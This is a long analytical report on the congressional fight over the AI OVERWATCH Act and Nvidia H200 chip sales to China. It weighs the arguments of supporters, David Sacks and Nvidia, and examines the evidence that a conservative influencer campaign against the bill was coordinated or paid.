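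American Compass, a conservative economic think tank, was as concerned about industry as about the military. Its chief economist, Oren Cass, warned against repeating "the past generation's mistakes" by selling off an American advantage for short-term profit. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, made much the same argument when she cosponsored the Senate version in April. In the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), she says that China uses and copies American technology and then "puts us out of business". Both were worried about American industry as a whole, and neither spoke for a company that stood to gain from the bill.

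Companies that supported export limits often had something to gain. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. The day before the committee vote, he told Bloomberg that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026) reports that he met Warren and Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee in February.

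Khawam points out that American AI developers compete with Chinese companies that would benefit from American chips. Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason to support limits as well as the security reason Amodei gave. But commercial interest does not fully explain its position, because other American developers had a similar interest and did not take the same side.

In September 2026 Anthropic left the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). ITI had asked Congress to remove Mast's bill and two related bills from the annual defence bill, and Anthropic supported all three. ITI said its opposition reflected a "broad consensus" among its members, though individual companies may have disagreed.

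The commercial motive is clearer for Microsoft and Amazon, which buy large numbers of Nvidia chips for their data centres. Outlook Business' *Amazon Joins Microsoft to Push AI Bill*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that both companies supported the GAIN AI Act and its priority for American buyers. Supporting that act was not an endorsement of Mast's later bill, and his committee did not name either company among its backers. They could still benefit from his bill's protection for American supply and its licence exemption for trusted cloud companies.

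Democrats joined the bill's supporters after Mast added the ban on restricted chips. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, praised Mast for finding a compromise and supported the amended bill, as did Sydney Kamlager-Dove of California. In the Senate, Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire and Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada cosponsored the companion bill with Warren and three Republicans, including Banks.

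### Supporters who wanted a ban

Several supporters saw congressional review as a compromise. Members of Mast's committee had discussed a complete halt to H200 sales at the 14 January hearing, according to Medill on the Hill, a student news service. In December, Meeks had introduced a bill to ban sales of the H200 and other advanced chips to countries of concern. At the markup, he said he wished Mast's bill did the same, but he voted for it because it would delay H200 sales and let Congress examine them.

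Some Republicans also gave reasons that went beyond the bill's text. Crawford said the United States must "starve China of the compute they need to compete". Keith Self of Texas, another original cosponsor, said the chips "should and will stay in the United States". Banks told the Hudson audience in June that he hoped the country would "draw a red line" and "never send" its AI chips to China, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *JUST IN* (2026).

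McGuire, whose estimate FDD Action used to support the bill, gave the most developed argument for a ban. According to Khawam, McGuire believes no policy can allow chip sales to China and still be enforceable and protect national security. American officials cannot easily check what happens to chips inside China, so he concluded that the only sensible policy was to stop exporting AI chips there. He was objecting to the January rule, but his argument also applies to Mast's review process, because Congress would rely on BIS's assurances about the buyer, and BIS would have the same difficulty checking them.

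Mast had advised Trump against selling H200s, but he did not try to put that position into the bill. Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, proposed a non-binding statement that selling the chips to China endangered national security. Mast said the statement would "disregard" the bill's security conditions on sales, and the committee rejected it on party lines.

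## The case made by David Sacks and Nvidia

Sacks and Nvidia both wanted American companies to sell AI chips to China, and both opposed Mast's bill, but for different reasons. Sacks argued that selling China older chips would hold back Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, and keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Nvidia argued that its sales supported American jobs and that one government department was enough to supervise the sales. The two also disagreed about how good the chips sold to China should be.

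### How Sacks defined winning

Sacks, who co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures before joining the White House, denied that his policy was soft on China. "I consider myself to be a China hawk," he said in a television interview on 6 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Trump's AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025).

In the same interview, available on Dailymotion, he said he judged the AI race by global market share. The United States would have won if American technology had about 80 percent of the world market in five years, and lost if Chinese technology did. In that case, he said, the world might be using Huawei's chips and DeepSeek's models. He said the United States had already lost this way in 5G mobile networks.

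Sacks took this idea from the software industry, where a platform with many users attracts developers, whose products then attract more users. He returned to it at Davos on 20 January 2026, the day before Mast's committee voted. Combs (2026) reports in *UAE partnership will help US win AI race, says Trump adviser* that Sacks said the winners were the companies that built the biggest ecosystems. He gave the example of Microsoft and Intel, which dominated desktop computing in the 1990s.

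The argument is clearest for sales to countries other than China. Sacks said the Biden administration was wrong to limit chip sales to the Gulf states, because a country that cannot buy American technology will turn to China's. Sales to China are a harder case, and he acknowledged that there were "arguments on both sides". His market-share test is also inconclusive there. If DeepSeek trains a popular model on Nvidia's chips, both countries gain market share, the United States in chips and China in models.

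### The argument for selling to China

Sacks's case for selling to China has four steps:

1. Chinese companies will get AI chips from someone. If they cannot buy from Nvidia, they will buy from Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers.
2. Huawei will use those sales to expand, and will then compete with American companies in the rest of the world.
3. Chinese developers who build their AI on American chips will come to depend on them, which gives the US government leverage over China.
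4. To use that leverage, the president must be free to allow or stop sales as he sees fit.

Sacks himself made the points about Huawei in several interviews. Khawam attributes the argument about leverage to him, and Sacks's opposition to Mast's bill implies the point about the president.

The administration had some evidence that Huawei could replace Nvidia. Trump approved the H200 after concluding that Huawei already offered systems with comparable performance, according to an unnamed source in Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025). The source said officials had considered options ranging from selling China no AI chips to flooding the Chinese market to overwhelm Huawei. One of the Huawei systems was the CloudMatrix 384, which links hundreds of processors to make up for the weakness of each one, according to a second Bloomberg article, republished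 by Advisor Perspectives (2025).

That comparison concerns the quality of Huawei's systems and gives little indication of how many Huawei can build. If China's output was as small as IFP estimated, many Chinese companies that could not buy from Nvidia would have had to go without.

Sacks also defended the H20 sales as a way to limit Huawei's growth. He said the United States should not "hand Huawei the entire Chinese market" when Nvidia could win a large part of it with a weaker chip, according to the hardware news site Wccftech. He said Huawei could use its Chinese sales to grow large enough to compete with the United States globally.

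Sacks wanted to sell China what he called a "deprecated" chip, one that American companies had already moved beyond, rather than the best American chips. In the October interview, he said there was "a pretty strong argument" against selling the best chips because they would help China too much. But he thought that selling nothing would "accelerate their desire to be independent of the American stack", meaning American chips and the software that runs on them.

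Sacks complained that people who had accepted H20 sales under President Biden objected only when Trump allowed them too, with a licence requirement and a 15 percent charge. He had a point about the H20, which Nvidia could sell freely under Biden because it fell just below the export limits. But the Biden-era rules did restrict the far more powerful H200, so the H20 sales are not a precedent for selling it.

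By December, Sacks was calling the H200 a "lagging" chip as well. The administration justified the sales partly by saying that the H200 was 18 months behind Nvidia's latest products, but it was still ahead of Huawei's best chip. Sacks's plan depended on the H200 being at least competitive with Huawei's chips, because Chinese companies would otherwise have little reason to buy it. Every H200 sold in place of a Huawei chip would therefore probably give a Chinese company a better chip than Huawei could supply.

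The leverage argument rests on the time and money it takes to move software written for one maker's chips to another's. If Chinese companies had built their AI on Nvidia's chips, the US government could threaten to cut off the next generation. It could not take back the chips it had already let them buy, so the threat would work only while China still wanted more. People disagreed about whether China would let its companies become that dependent, and Sacks himself soon had doubts.

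### Sacks's doubts in December

On 12 December 2025, four days after Trump announced the H200 decision, Sacks told Bloomberg that China was "rejecting our chips", and he thought this was because it wanted "semiconductor independence". He later said he was referring to a *Financial Times* report that the Chinese government planned to make companies justify each purchase.

Sacks said the administration had calculated that selling China lagging chips would take market share from Huawei, but he thought "the Chinese government has figured that out". He believed China was keeping the H200 out to support and subsidise Huawei. Bloomberg had just reported that China was considering incentives worth up to $70 billion for its chip industry.

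Sacks had argued that refusing to sell would speed up China's drive for independence, but he now admitted that China wanted independence even when the United States offered to sell. If so, the offer might do little to change China's plans. He still defended the decision, and his remarks at Davos five weeks later show that he had not given up on winning through market share.

He also said at Davos that critics talked about AI chips as if they were diamonds "that can be smuggled in a suitcase", when the latest AI computers were more like "giant mainframes" and were "easy to inspect and validate". He was discussing a data centre in the United Arab Emirates, where detailed security agreements would apply. His argument about smuggling did not address Mast's main concern, which was that Chinese companies would buy the chips legally and use them to help China's military.

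### What "Correct" endorsed

Sacks opposed Mast's bill on 15 January by sharing a post from Wall Street Mav, an X account with 1.7 million followers, and adding only the word "Correct." He had urged senators to drop the GAIN AI Act the previous September, according to the law firm Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025).

Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, an article in a newsletter from the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, gives the wording of the post. It made four main claims about the bill:

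- It would take away Trump's authority as commander in chief and undermine his "America First" strategy.
- It would "restrict the President's ability to restrict AI chip export controls".
- It would handicap Trump's efforts to put the United States in a favourable position against China.
- "Never Trumpers" and people who had worked for Presidents Obama and Biden were orchestrating it.

Sacks did not say which of these he meant. Taken literally, "Correct" covers the whole post, including the claim about who was behind the bill. Model Republic acknowledges that he may have meant to endorse only the post's broader argument about presidential power, which is plausible because that was the post's main subject.

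The post was wrong about the bill's origins, since Mast and all his cosponsors at that point were Republicans. The claim about the commander in chief is also weak, because Congress gave the government the power to license AI chips in the Export Control Reform Act.

The claim that the bill would restrict the president's ability to restrict exports is backwards. Under the December text, the only version Mast had introduced by then, the administration could still refuse any sale, but it would have been harder for it to approve one.

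The claim that the bill would handicap Trump is the most defensible of the four. The freeze on licences and the 30-day wait would have prevented Trump from promising China immediate delivery of H200s in a trade deal. Anyone who thinks chip sales are a useful bargaining tool has reason to object to that.

In his post on 15 January, Sacks did not make this argument or give any other reason for opposing the bill, and he cited no clause and proposed no changes. The post showed that the president's top AI adviser opposed the bill, but it was not a formal statement of the administration's position. It is also not evidence that he helped to organise the wider social media campaign against the bill.

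### "Huawei's Employee of the Month"

An unnamed person whom Axios described as a close White House ally said, "Brian Mast appears to be positioning himself as Huawei's Employee of the Month." The ally also asked whether Mast really thought it wise to take foreign policy away from Trump and give it to "whichever party is in control of Congress".

The jibe about Huawei depends on the first two steps of Sacks's argument. If Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei instead, a bill that limits Nvidia's sales helps Huawei, whatever Mast intended. Mast told Axios that he was no fan of Huawei, that its chips were inferior and that he was the one standing up to China.

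His reply did not fully answer the charge, because a company can profit from inferior products if its customers have no alternative. But the quality of Huawei's chips matters to the larger dispute. Mast was willing to let Huawei sell more chips if Chinese AI developers ended up with less computing power, while the White House ally judged the bill by its effect on Huawei's business.

The remark about party control referred to the possibility that Democrats might win the House in the November 2026 elections. It overstated what a Democratic majority could do with the bill, because stopping a sale would probably take enough votes to override Trump's veto.

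### Nvidia's arguments

Huang objected mainly that the bill would involve Congress in work that already belonged to the Commerce Department. He said there was "good reason" for giving export controls to Commerce, and added, "One source in the government to enforce laws I think is plenty." Model Republic takes the quotation from Punchbowl News, which covers Congress.

A company that sells complex products understandably prefers to deal with one regulator. Each additional review takes time, and a customer may go elsewhere while it waits. The process would also be less predictable, because a sale that met every written condition could still fail because of politics.

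The bill would leave Commerce in charge of licensing and enforcement, and other agencies already review applications alongside it. Huang's argument is therefore more convincing about delay than about who would enforce the law.

Darrell Issa, a California Republican on Mast's committee, raised a similar concern at the markup. He said the bill began to turn Congress into a regulator and that "Congress is not a good regulator", according to Roll Call. He worried that the wait could hold up chip production, and suggested that Congress hold its review at the start of the application process instead of the end. That change would have met part of Nvidia's objection while keeping Congress involved. Issa voted "present" on the bill.

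Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, made the economic argument, telling Axios that America should want its companies to compete for "vetted and approved commercial business, supporting real jobs for real Americans". He also said the administration's critics were "unintentionally promoting the interests of foreign competitors" on US entity lists, which name foreign organisations, including Huawei, that are subject to special export restrictions.

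Rizzo did not say how many jobs depended on sales to China. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so the American jobs would mostly be in design, software and sales. Profits from China could also help pay for research. When Rizzo called the sales "vetted and approved", he assumed that the existing vetting was good enough. Mast complained that it was not, and that BIS might approve sales to companies with links to China's military.

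Nvidia had made a broader case against export controls in December, saying that "three years of overbroad export controls fueled America's foreign competitors" and cost taxpayers billions of dollars. On 3 December, Huang met Trump and then Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee. He told reporters that day that he shared concerns about selling AI chips to China but did not think restrictions had slowed its progress (Brown, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*).

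Huang also said that he supported export controls and that American companies should have "the best and the most and first". This sounds close to the principle of the GAIN AI Act, but Nvidia opposed making it law.

### Where Huang and Sacks differed

Huang disagreed with Sacks's view that Nvidia should sell China second-best chips. He said Nvidia couldn't "degrade the chips" it sold there because Chinese buyers would not accept them, and he wanted to offer "the most competitive chips we can". Five days later, Trump approved the H200. Some officials saw that decision as a compromise, since Nvidia had been pushing to sell China a version of Blackwell.

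Sacks wanted to sell China chips good enough to compete with Huawei's but not to help China catch up. Huang's remarks suggest that this range may be narrow or may not exist. China had already discouraged its companies from buying the H20, which was much weaker than the H200. If China would accept only the best chips, the policy of selling it older ones would fail, and the administration would have to choose between selling chips it considered dangerous and leaving the market to Huawei.

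Sacks and Nvidia had more similar views of the AI race. In a talk at CSIS, a Washington think tank, transcribed as *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI*, Huang described AI as a set of layers, of which models are only one. He said the four best-known American systems, including ChatGPT and Claude, were among about 1.5 million AI models in the world. Many of the others work with things like proteins, robots or financial data.

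On this view, it matters a great deal whose chips all those models run on, and Nvidia's sales in China are part of America's lead. People who think the race is mainly about building the most powerful model tend to see those sales as helping a competitor. Huang later supported tighter controls, but in January 2026 he firmly opposed Mast's bill.

### What Nvidia stood to lose

Huang had estimated that the Chinese market for data-centre chips was worth $50 billion in 2025. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the possible revenue from the H200 at about $10 billion a year, if China accepted the chips. Nvidia had removed China's data-centre market from its published forecasts, so the bill threatened revenue that the company hoped to win but was not forecasting.

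The December text would have delayed that revenue and made it less certain, because Nvidia would have had to wait out the freeze and then risk a fight in Congress over each sale.

The substitute that the committee approved on 21 January put more sales at risk. Khawam writes that its ban on restricted chips would close off a market worth "tens of billions of dollars" as new generations of chips appeared.

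The ban would not have cost Nvidia any Blackwell sales straight away, but it would have removed the chance that Trump would change his mind and allow them. That chance had some value to Nvidia after the reversals of 2025. AMD had a similar interest because the bill also covered its MI325X, though its AI chip business was smaller.

Nvidia's financial interest affected how some members of Congress received its arguments. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican on the Senate Banking Committee, skipped the December meeting. He said Huang was not an objective source on whether to sell chips to China because he had "more money than the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost" and wanted still more. Mike Rounds of South Dakota attended the meeting and called it "a very healthy discussion." He said Nvidia understood that export controls were important for national security.

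Democrats were not invited. Warren accused Huang of lobbying Republicans "in secret" and said he should testify at a public hearing.

### Questions about Sacks's interests, and his later role

Critics also asked whether Sacks could separate his government work from his investments. He was a special government employee, a temporary official who may work up to 130 days a year and can keep outside business interests. *The New York Times* published an investigation headlined "Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends". *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself*, a post on the artists' rights blog The Trichordist, used the investigation to criticise his AI policy.

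Weiss (2025), in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*, reported that Sacks and Craft Ventures had sold more than $200 million in crypto investments after his appointment. The sales reduced one possible conflict of interest but did not concern AI. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile by a group that monitors business influence on government, lists Craft Ventures' investments in the defence contractor Anduril and the AI coding company Replit.

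Neither company sells AI chips, so these investments are not evidence that Sacks would have profited from Nvidia's sales to China. The criticism is stronger as a general objection to an investor in AI companies also shaping AI policy.

Sacks stepped down as AI and crypto czar on 26 March 2026, telling Bloomberg that his time as a special government employee had ended, according to Reuters. He became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which makes recommendations but does not run export policy. The cryptocurrency site Coin360 lists Huang as a member, so two of the bill's leading opponents were now advising Trump through the same council.

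In June Sacks criticised a proposal for the government to take ownership stakes in leading AI companies, although Trump seemed open to the idea (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). Sacks was still co-chair of the council in July.

After he left, the administration continued to support selling older chips. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States did not need further restrictions on sales of Nvidia's older chips to China, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

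## The social media campaign against the bill

On 15 and 16 January 2026, twelve conservative accounts on X published thirteen posts attacking the bill, including the one Sacks called "Correct". Tyler Johnston collected them on 17 January in Model Republic, the Midas Project's newsletter, and asked whether someone had paid for them. Their wording suggests that several posters worked from a common text, but it does not show that anyone paid them. No one has publicly established who organised the posts, if anyone did.

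### Who posted what

The table lists the posts in order, with US Eastern times and the follower counts that Model Republic recorded.

| Time | Account | Followers | Main claim about the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 10:49 am | Brad Parscale | 725,000 | A "Trojan horse" from Democrats who are lying to House Republicans |
| 10:55 am | Peter St Onge | 290,000 | Moves control of chip exports from Trump to Congress, where lobbyists rule |
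| 2:35 pm | Joey Mannarino | 658,000 | Democrats are forcing it through the House to tie Trump's hands |
| 3:37 pm | Eyal Yakoby | 251,000 | A "power grab" by Congress |
| 4:09 pm | Ryan Fournier | 1.2 million | Democrats and the "Deep State" are misleading House Republicans |
| 5:26 pm | Angel Kaay Lo | 16,000 | Hamstrings Trump's strategy by giving Congress a veto |
| 5:30 pm | Not Jerome Powell | 712,000 | Takes away Trump's authority as commander in chief |
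| 6:16 pm | Gentry Gevers | 16,000 | Costs Trump leverage and lets China lobby Congress for the best chips |
| 6:20 pm | Wall Street Mav | 1.7 million | "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff are behind it |
| 6:52 pm | Fight With Memes | 225,000 | Has a long list of Democratic sponsors |
| 8:37 pm | Laura Loomer | 1.8 million | "Pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight" |
| Friday 11:53 am | Defiant L's | 1.6 million | Hands foreign policy to Congress and blocks action against China |
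| 2:15 pm | Eyal Yakoby | 251,000 | Never Trump figures and former officials are driving it |

Parscale, who posted first, led the digital side of Trump's 2016 campaign and managed his 2020 campaign until July of that year. Loomer, a conservative activist, had the largest following and ended her post with "Kill the bill." The twelve accounts had about 9.2 million followers in total, though many people probably follow more than one of them. Model Republic did not report how many people saw the posts.

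The bill had attracted little public attention since December, but that Thursday a dozen political commentators took up the subject, using the same words. AI chips were in the news because Trump had signed the tariff proclamation the day before and Mast's committee had held its hearing on AI competition with China. That could explain the timing of the commentary, but it does not explain the shared wording.

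Almost all the posters presented themselves as tougher on China than the bill's supporters. None of the passages that Model Republic quotes defends selling chips to China or mentions that Trump had just cleared the way for H200 sales. Someone who knew of the bill only from these posts could easily have concluded that Trump was keeping chips from China and that Congress wanted to let China buy them.

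Two posts also blamed Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Loomer listed him among the bill's supporters in the media. According to Reuters, Wall Street Mav claimed that Amodei had hired former Biden staffers to push the issue. An Anthropic spokesperson declined to comment on the claims or the bill.

### The claim that Democrats were behind the bill

Five of the twelve accounts presented the bill as a Democratic project, although Mast and all his cosponsors at the time were Republicans. Fight With Memes wrote that the bill's sponsors were "a long list of degenerate Democrats". Mannarino claimed that Democrats were forcing it through the House, but Republicans held the majority and Mast decided when his committee would vote.

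Parscale, Fournier and Not Jerome Powell made a slightly different claim, that Democrats had deceived House Republicans into backing the bill. That is harder to disprove, but it is not very plausible, because the Republican cosponsors included the chairmen of the House intelligence committee and the select committee on China, who had their own knowledge of chip exports.

Loomer's version had more basis. She described "Never-Trumpers", former Biden staffers and Amodei as the bill's main supporters in the media, not as its authors. Amodei was a prominent critic of chip sales to China, and some Democrats wanted stricter limits than Mast did.

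Anyone who looked up H.R. 6875 would have found its sponsors' names, so whoever ran the Fight With Memes account probably relied on someone else's description of the bill. The mistake about the sponsors is not by itself a sign of an organised campaign, because careless users often repeat what they read.

### Signs of a common source

Johnston's method was to compare the posts and count the phrases they shared. He found that:

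- eight accounts wrote about winning or losing the "AI race"
- seven said the bill would "strip" Trump of power, authority or control
- five said it would hand control to Congress or the Democrats
- four invoked Trump's authority as commander in chief
- four warned of a "veto" for Congress or the Democrats
- two used the phrase "Democrats and their Deep State partners"
- two typed "Al", with a lowercase L, where they meant "AI".

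The first of these counts is very weak evidence, because politicians in both parties talk about an AI race. Mast's own hearing the day before was called "Winning the AI Arms Race against the Chinese Communist Party". "Strip" is also a common word in political argument, although seven uses by twelve accounts is a lot. The phrase about the Deep State is much stronger evidence, because two people are unlikely to choose the same six words by chance.

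The quoted posts contain other overlaps that Johnston did not count. Both Parscale and Not Jerome Powell wrote that "House Republicans are being lied to". Wall Street Mav and Not Jerome Powell both opened by describing how the AI Overwatch Act would affect Trump's authority as commander in chief, and both used the phrase "is being proposed to". Yakoby's second post follows Wall Street Mav's almost point by point but in different words, such as "prominent" instead of "notable" for Never Trumpers and "advantageously" instead of "favorably".

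Some of this could be ordinary copying, since Yakoby had 20 hours to read Wall Street Mav's post and reword it. Copying is a less convincing explanation for Not Jerome Powell, whose post shares a distinctive phrase or error with four other accounts. Three of the four had posted earlier that day, so the author could have borrowed a little from each, and Wall Street Mav could then have borrowed from that post. A simpler explanation is that they all had the same talking points.

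The typing error also suggests that Mannarino and Not Jerome Powell pasted from the same source. A capital I and a lowercase L look identical in many typefaces, but pasting does not turn one into the other, so someone probably introduced the mistake earlier, for instance by scanning a document. Their posts otherwise have little wording in common, which makes it less likely that one simply copied the other. Johnston calls the error rare but does not estimate how often people make it.

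He also does not explain how he found the posts or how many others about the bill appeared in those two days. If hundreds of conservatives were discussing it in their own words, a dozen similar posts would be less striking. One of his counts also looks too high. He lists three references to Trump's "constitutionally mandated authority", but in the passages he quotes, only Not Jerome Powell uses that phrase, while two others use "constitutional authority".

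Later accounts overstated the evidence. Johnston had documented twelve accounts whose posts mostly differed, but a month later he wrote that "over a dozen" accounts had posted "almost identical" attacks. Techdirt's *Right Wing Influencers Caught Copy Pasting Identical Rants Against New AI Regulations* said that the posts all included the same language and typos. Only two of the posts shared a typo, and no two were identical.

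At least some of the posts still seem likely to have had a common source. That source need not have paid anyone, since campaigns and advocacy groups routinely send talking points to sympathetic commentators, who use them for free. Johnston acknowledges that this may have happened here.

### The link to Influenceable

Johnston suspected Influenceable, a company that recruits conservative social media figures to promote films and political causes. The Texas Tribune described how the company operated in 2023, when it appeared to be recruiting people to defend Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, after the state's House of Representatives impeached him.

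A conservative website, Current Revolt, had published screenshots of the company's recruitment messages. One message offered influencers $50 to share a post from Paxton's account by 26 July and linked to a payment page. On 26 July, an influencer who had attended an Influenceable event shared that post with his 144,000 followers. Before the impeachment vote in May, at least six people who later went to the same event had published very similar attacks on the Speaker of the Texas House, with the same unusual hashtags. The *Tribune* looked at four leading influencers and found that most had rarely, if ever, posted about Texas politics or Paxton before that month.

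According to Model Republic, the journalist Nick Sortor revealed a second case in March 2025. Influenceable had been paying conservatives $1,000 or more per post to oppose limits on buying soda with food stamps, and gave them talking points and pictures of Trump drinking Diet Coke.

The January posts resemble these campaigns, and six of the twelve accounts had some past connection with the company or its projects. The connections vary a great deal in strength:

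- Parscale's company, Campaign Nucleus, is a partner of Influenceable, and he spoke at the 2023 event.
- Gevers was a recruiter for Influenceable, as the Midas Project discovered after it published the January article.
- Wall Street Mav and Defiant L's had published posts, which they labelled as paid partnerships, about *Homestead*, a film that Influenceable promoted.
- Loomer and Fournier had defended Paxton and praised films that Influenceable promoted.

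The last of these is weak evidence, because a conservative activist might well support Paxton or like a film without being paid to. The stronger evidence shows only that some of these people had worked with Influenceable before. The two accounts that made the same typing error, Mannarino and Not Jerome Powell, are not among the six.

Johnston wrote that he did not know whether Influenceable had organised the posts, and that another organisation, or none, might have been involved. He later said that even the discovery about Gevers was "not a smoking gun", because the same influencers may work for several firms or join in without pay.

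On the Friday night, Model Republic asked Nvidia, Influenceable and the nine accounts it could reach for comment. It published the next day, which gave them very little time to reply, and none had done so. Nvidia also did not respond to the Daily Caller News Foundation or Reuters.

In an earlier controversy, critics suggested that someone was paying Loomer to attack allies of Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. She replied, "I am not paid for my posts", according to The Bulwark's *Is Laura Loomer for Sale?* Her denial was general enough to cover later posts, but she was not answering a question about the AI Overwatch Act.

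### Mast's accusation against Nvidia

Mast blamed the chip industry before Johnston's article appeared. He told Axios that the industry would "do their best to intimidate" because it did not want anything to stop it from selling chips to China.

Mast became more specific after Johnston published. Besides accusing Huang of using "paid minions", he wrote on X that every "so-called MAGA influencer being paid to push this garbage should be embarrassed". He said they had copied "NVIDIA talking points" so closely that they repeated a typo. He also called Nvidia a "woke DEI company", an insult aimed at the conservative audience the influencers were trying to reach.

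Mast claimed that the posters used a common text, that someone paid them, and that Nvidia was responsible. Only the first claim has much evidence. The Daily Caller News Foundation, which was sympathetic to his complaint, reported that there was no direct evidence of a paid campaign.

Nvidia had a motive to oppose the bill, which threatened sales worth billions of dollars. But AMD would have faced the same restrictions, and people loyal to Trump had political reasons to oppose any limit on his power. Motive alone therefore doesn't establish which of them was behind the campaign.

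The content of the posts gives little reason to think Nvidia was behind them either. The quoted posts contain none of the arguments the company made in public, which were that one department was enough to control exports, that chip sales supported American jobs and that restrictions helped foreign competitors. They are about Trump's authority and the danger of giving power to Democrats, the same complaint an unnamed White House ally made to Axios. Mast had no visible basis for calling these themes Nvidia's talking points, although a public relations firm working for the company might have chosen them because they would appeal to Republicans.

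### Similar posts about a Florida bill

A month later, a second group of conservative accounts attacked Florida House Bill 1007, a state bill to regulate large data centres. In *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign*, Johnston documented seven posts by five accounts between Sunday 22 February and Monday evening, the night before a committee vote. Fournier was the only person who had also posted in January.

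All seven posts warned of higher taxes or costs, and six said the bill went against Trump or his agenda. On the Monday evening, Chuck Callesto and Bo Loudon posted nine minutes apart. Both addressed the Speaker of the Florida House, said the bill "kills" jobs and "directly undermines" Trump's programme, and ended with the same two emojis.

Some of the Sunday posts are less suspicious than they look in a list. Juanita Broaddrick began hers with "Absolutely spot on" and Fournier began his with "Dead right", so they were apparently responding to another post. People who agree with a post tend to repeat what is in it. Johnston also emphasized that both groups of posts fell within a 27-hour window. This is probably a coincidence, since it is hard to see why anyone planning a campaign would choose 27 hours.

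The Monday posts are harder to explain without a shared script, which makes it more likely that someone was organising conservative influencers against AI legislation in early 2026. Four of the five accounts had promoted *Sound of Freedom*, a film about human trafficking that Influenceable marketed, but this connects them to Influenceable only indirectly, as in January.

If one organisation was behind both sets of posts, the Florida posts weaken the case against Nvidia in particular. Nvidia sells chips to data centres and would gain if Florida built more of them, but so would cloud companies, utilities and data-centre developers. Johnston names all of these as possible beneficiaries and says the funding remains unclear. Later in the article he writes of an industry "funding covert campaigns", though he had not established this.

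### What later investigations found

In November 2026 Model Republic published two investigations into other online campaigns that favoured Nvidia. The first, *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, identified more than 400 accounts that appeared to be run under false identities, including a nurse's aide and a pencil-sketch artist. It traced them to an Israeli influence operation that claimed to have closed.

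The network had been taking Nvidia's side since November 2025, before Mast introduced his bill. Republicans on his committee were frequent targets. One account questioned the competence of Bill Huizenga, a cosponsor of the bill. Dozens of accounts sent more than 100 replies to McGuire, the former official who wanted a complete ban on chip sales. Nvidia said it had only recently learned of the accounts and had tried and failed to find out who was behind them.

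These accounts differ from those that attacked the bill in January, several of which belong to well-known people posting under their own names. The network is evidence that someone was secretly promoting Nvidia's position, but not that the same client hired Parscale or Loomer.

The second investigation, by Philip Dowdell, is closer to the January case because it concerns real influencers. In Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, he concluded that the marketing company Urban Legend had probably paid more than 80 of them to promote articles about AI over more than a year. One article praised Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell H200s to China.

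Dowdell did not rely on similar wording. He followed the links in the posts:

1. An influencer posts a shortened link to an article.
2. A reader who clicks on it passes through another web address, which records a code for the influencer and the campaign.
3. The reader arrives at the article almost instantly, often at an address that names "urban_legend" as the source of the visit.

In an archived copy of its contract, Urban Legend promised influencers fees for "conversions", meaning clicks, sign-ups or donations that it could trace to them. Such tracking is much better evidence of payment than a repeated phrase, because a company that pays by the click needs to record which clicks each influencer brought in. Urban Legend declined to comment.

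The same method cannot show who was behind the January posts, because the passages Model Republic quoted contain no links to follow. Urban Legend is also a different company from Influenceable. A campaign could help Nvidia without having Nvidia as its client. An adviser to Innovation Council Action wrote some of the promoted articles. Dowdell links that group to Sacks, and it does not disclose its donors.

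One post in the Urban Legend campaigns carried an advertising label and mentioned Build American AI, which makes that group a likely sponsor. The group is connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. According to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, *WIRED* separately linked the group to a campaign that paid influencers to promote American AI and warn about China's. No comparable evidence of a sponsor has emerged for the January posts.

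### Why the law did not require an answer

Even if someone paid for the January posts, federal rules probably did not require the posters to disclose it. The Federal Trade Commission requires influencers to disclose payments for commercial promotion but exempts political messages, according to *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates* (2026), a *New York Times* investigation that ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer in August. The Federal Election Commission has considered rules for social media several times without adopting any.

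Wall Street Mav and Defiant L's labelled their posts about *Homestead* as paid, perhaps because the film is a commercial product. A bill in Congress is a political subject, so the lack of a label on their posts about the AI Overwatch Act is not evidence that those posts were unpaid.

Four states require influencers to disclose paid political messages, but only in state and local races. Texas adopted its rule in 2024, after the Paxton campaign. The general counsel of the Texas Ethics Commission said that "at least one business" was already paying people to shape political conversations. Model Republic believes the business was Influenceable.

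Fortune (2026) reported that the debate about extending such rules grew during the 2026 midterm campaign, but it was mostly about candidates. In June, Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced a bill that would require disclosure by anyone a candidate or political committee pays. A chipmaker that hired influencers to attack a bill is neither, so Takano's proposal would apparently not cover a case like this one.

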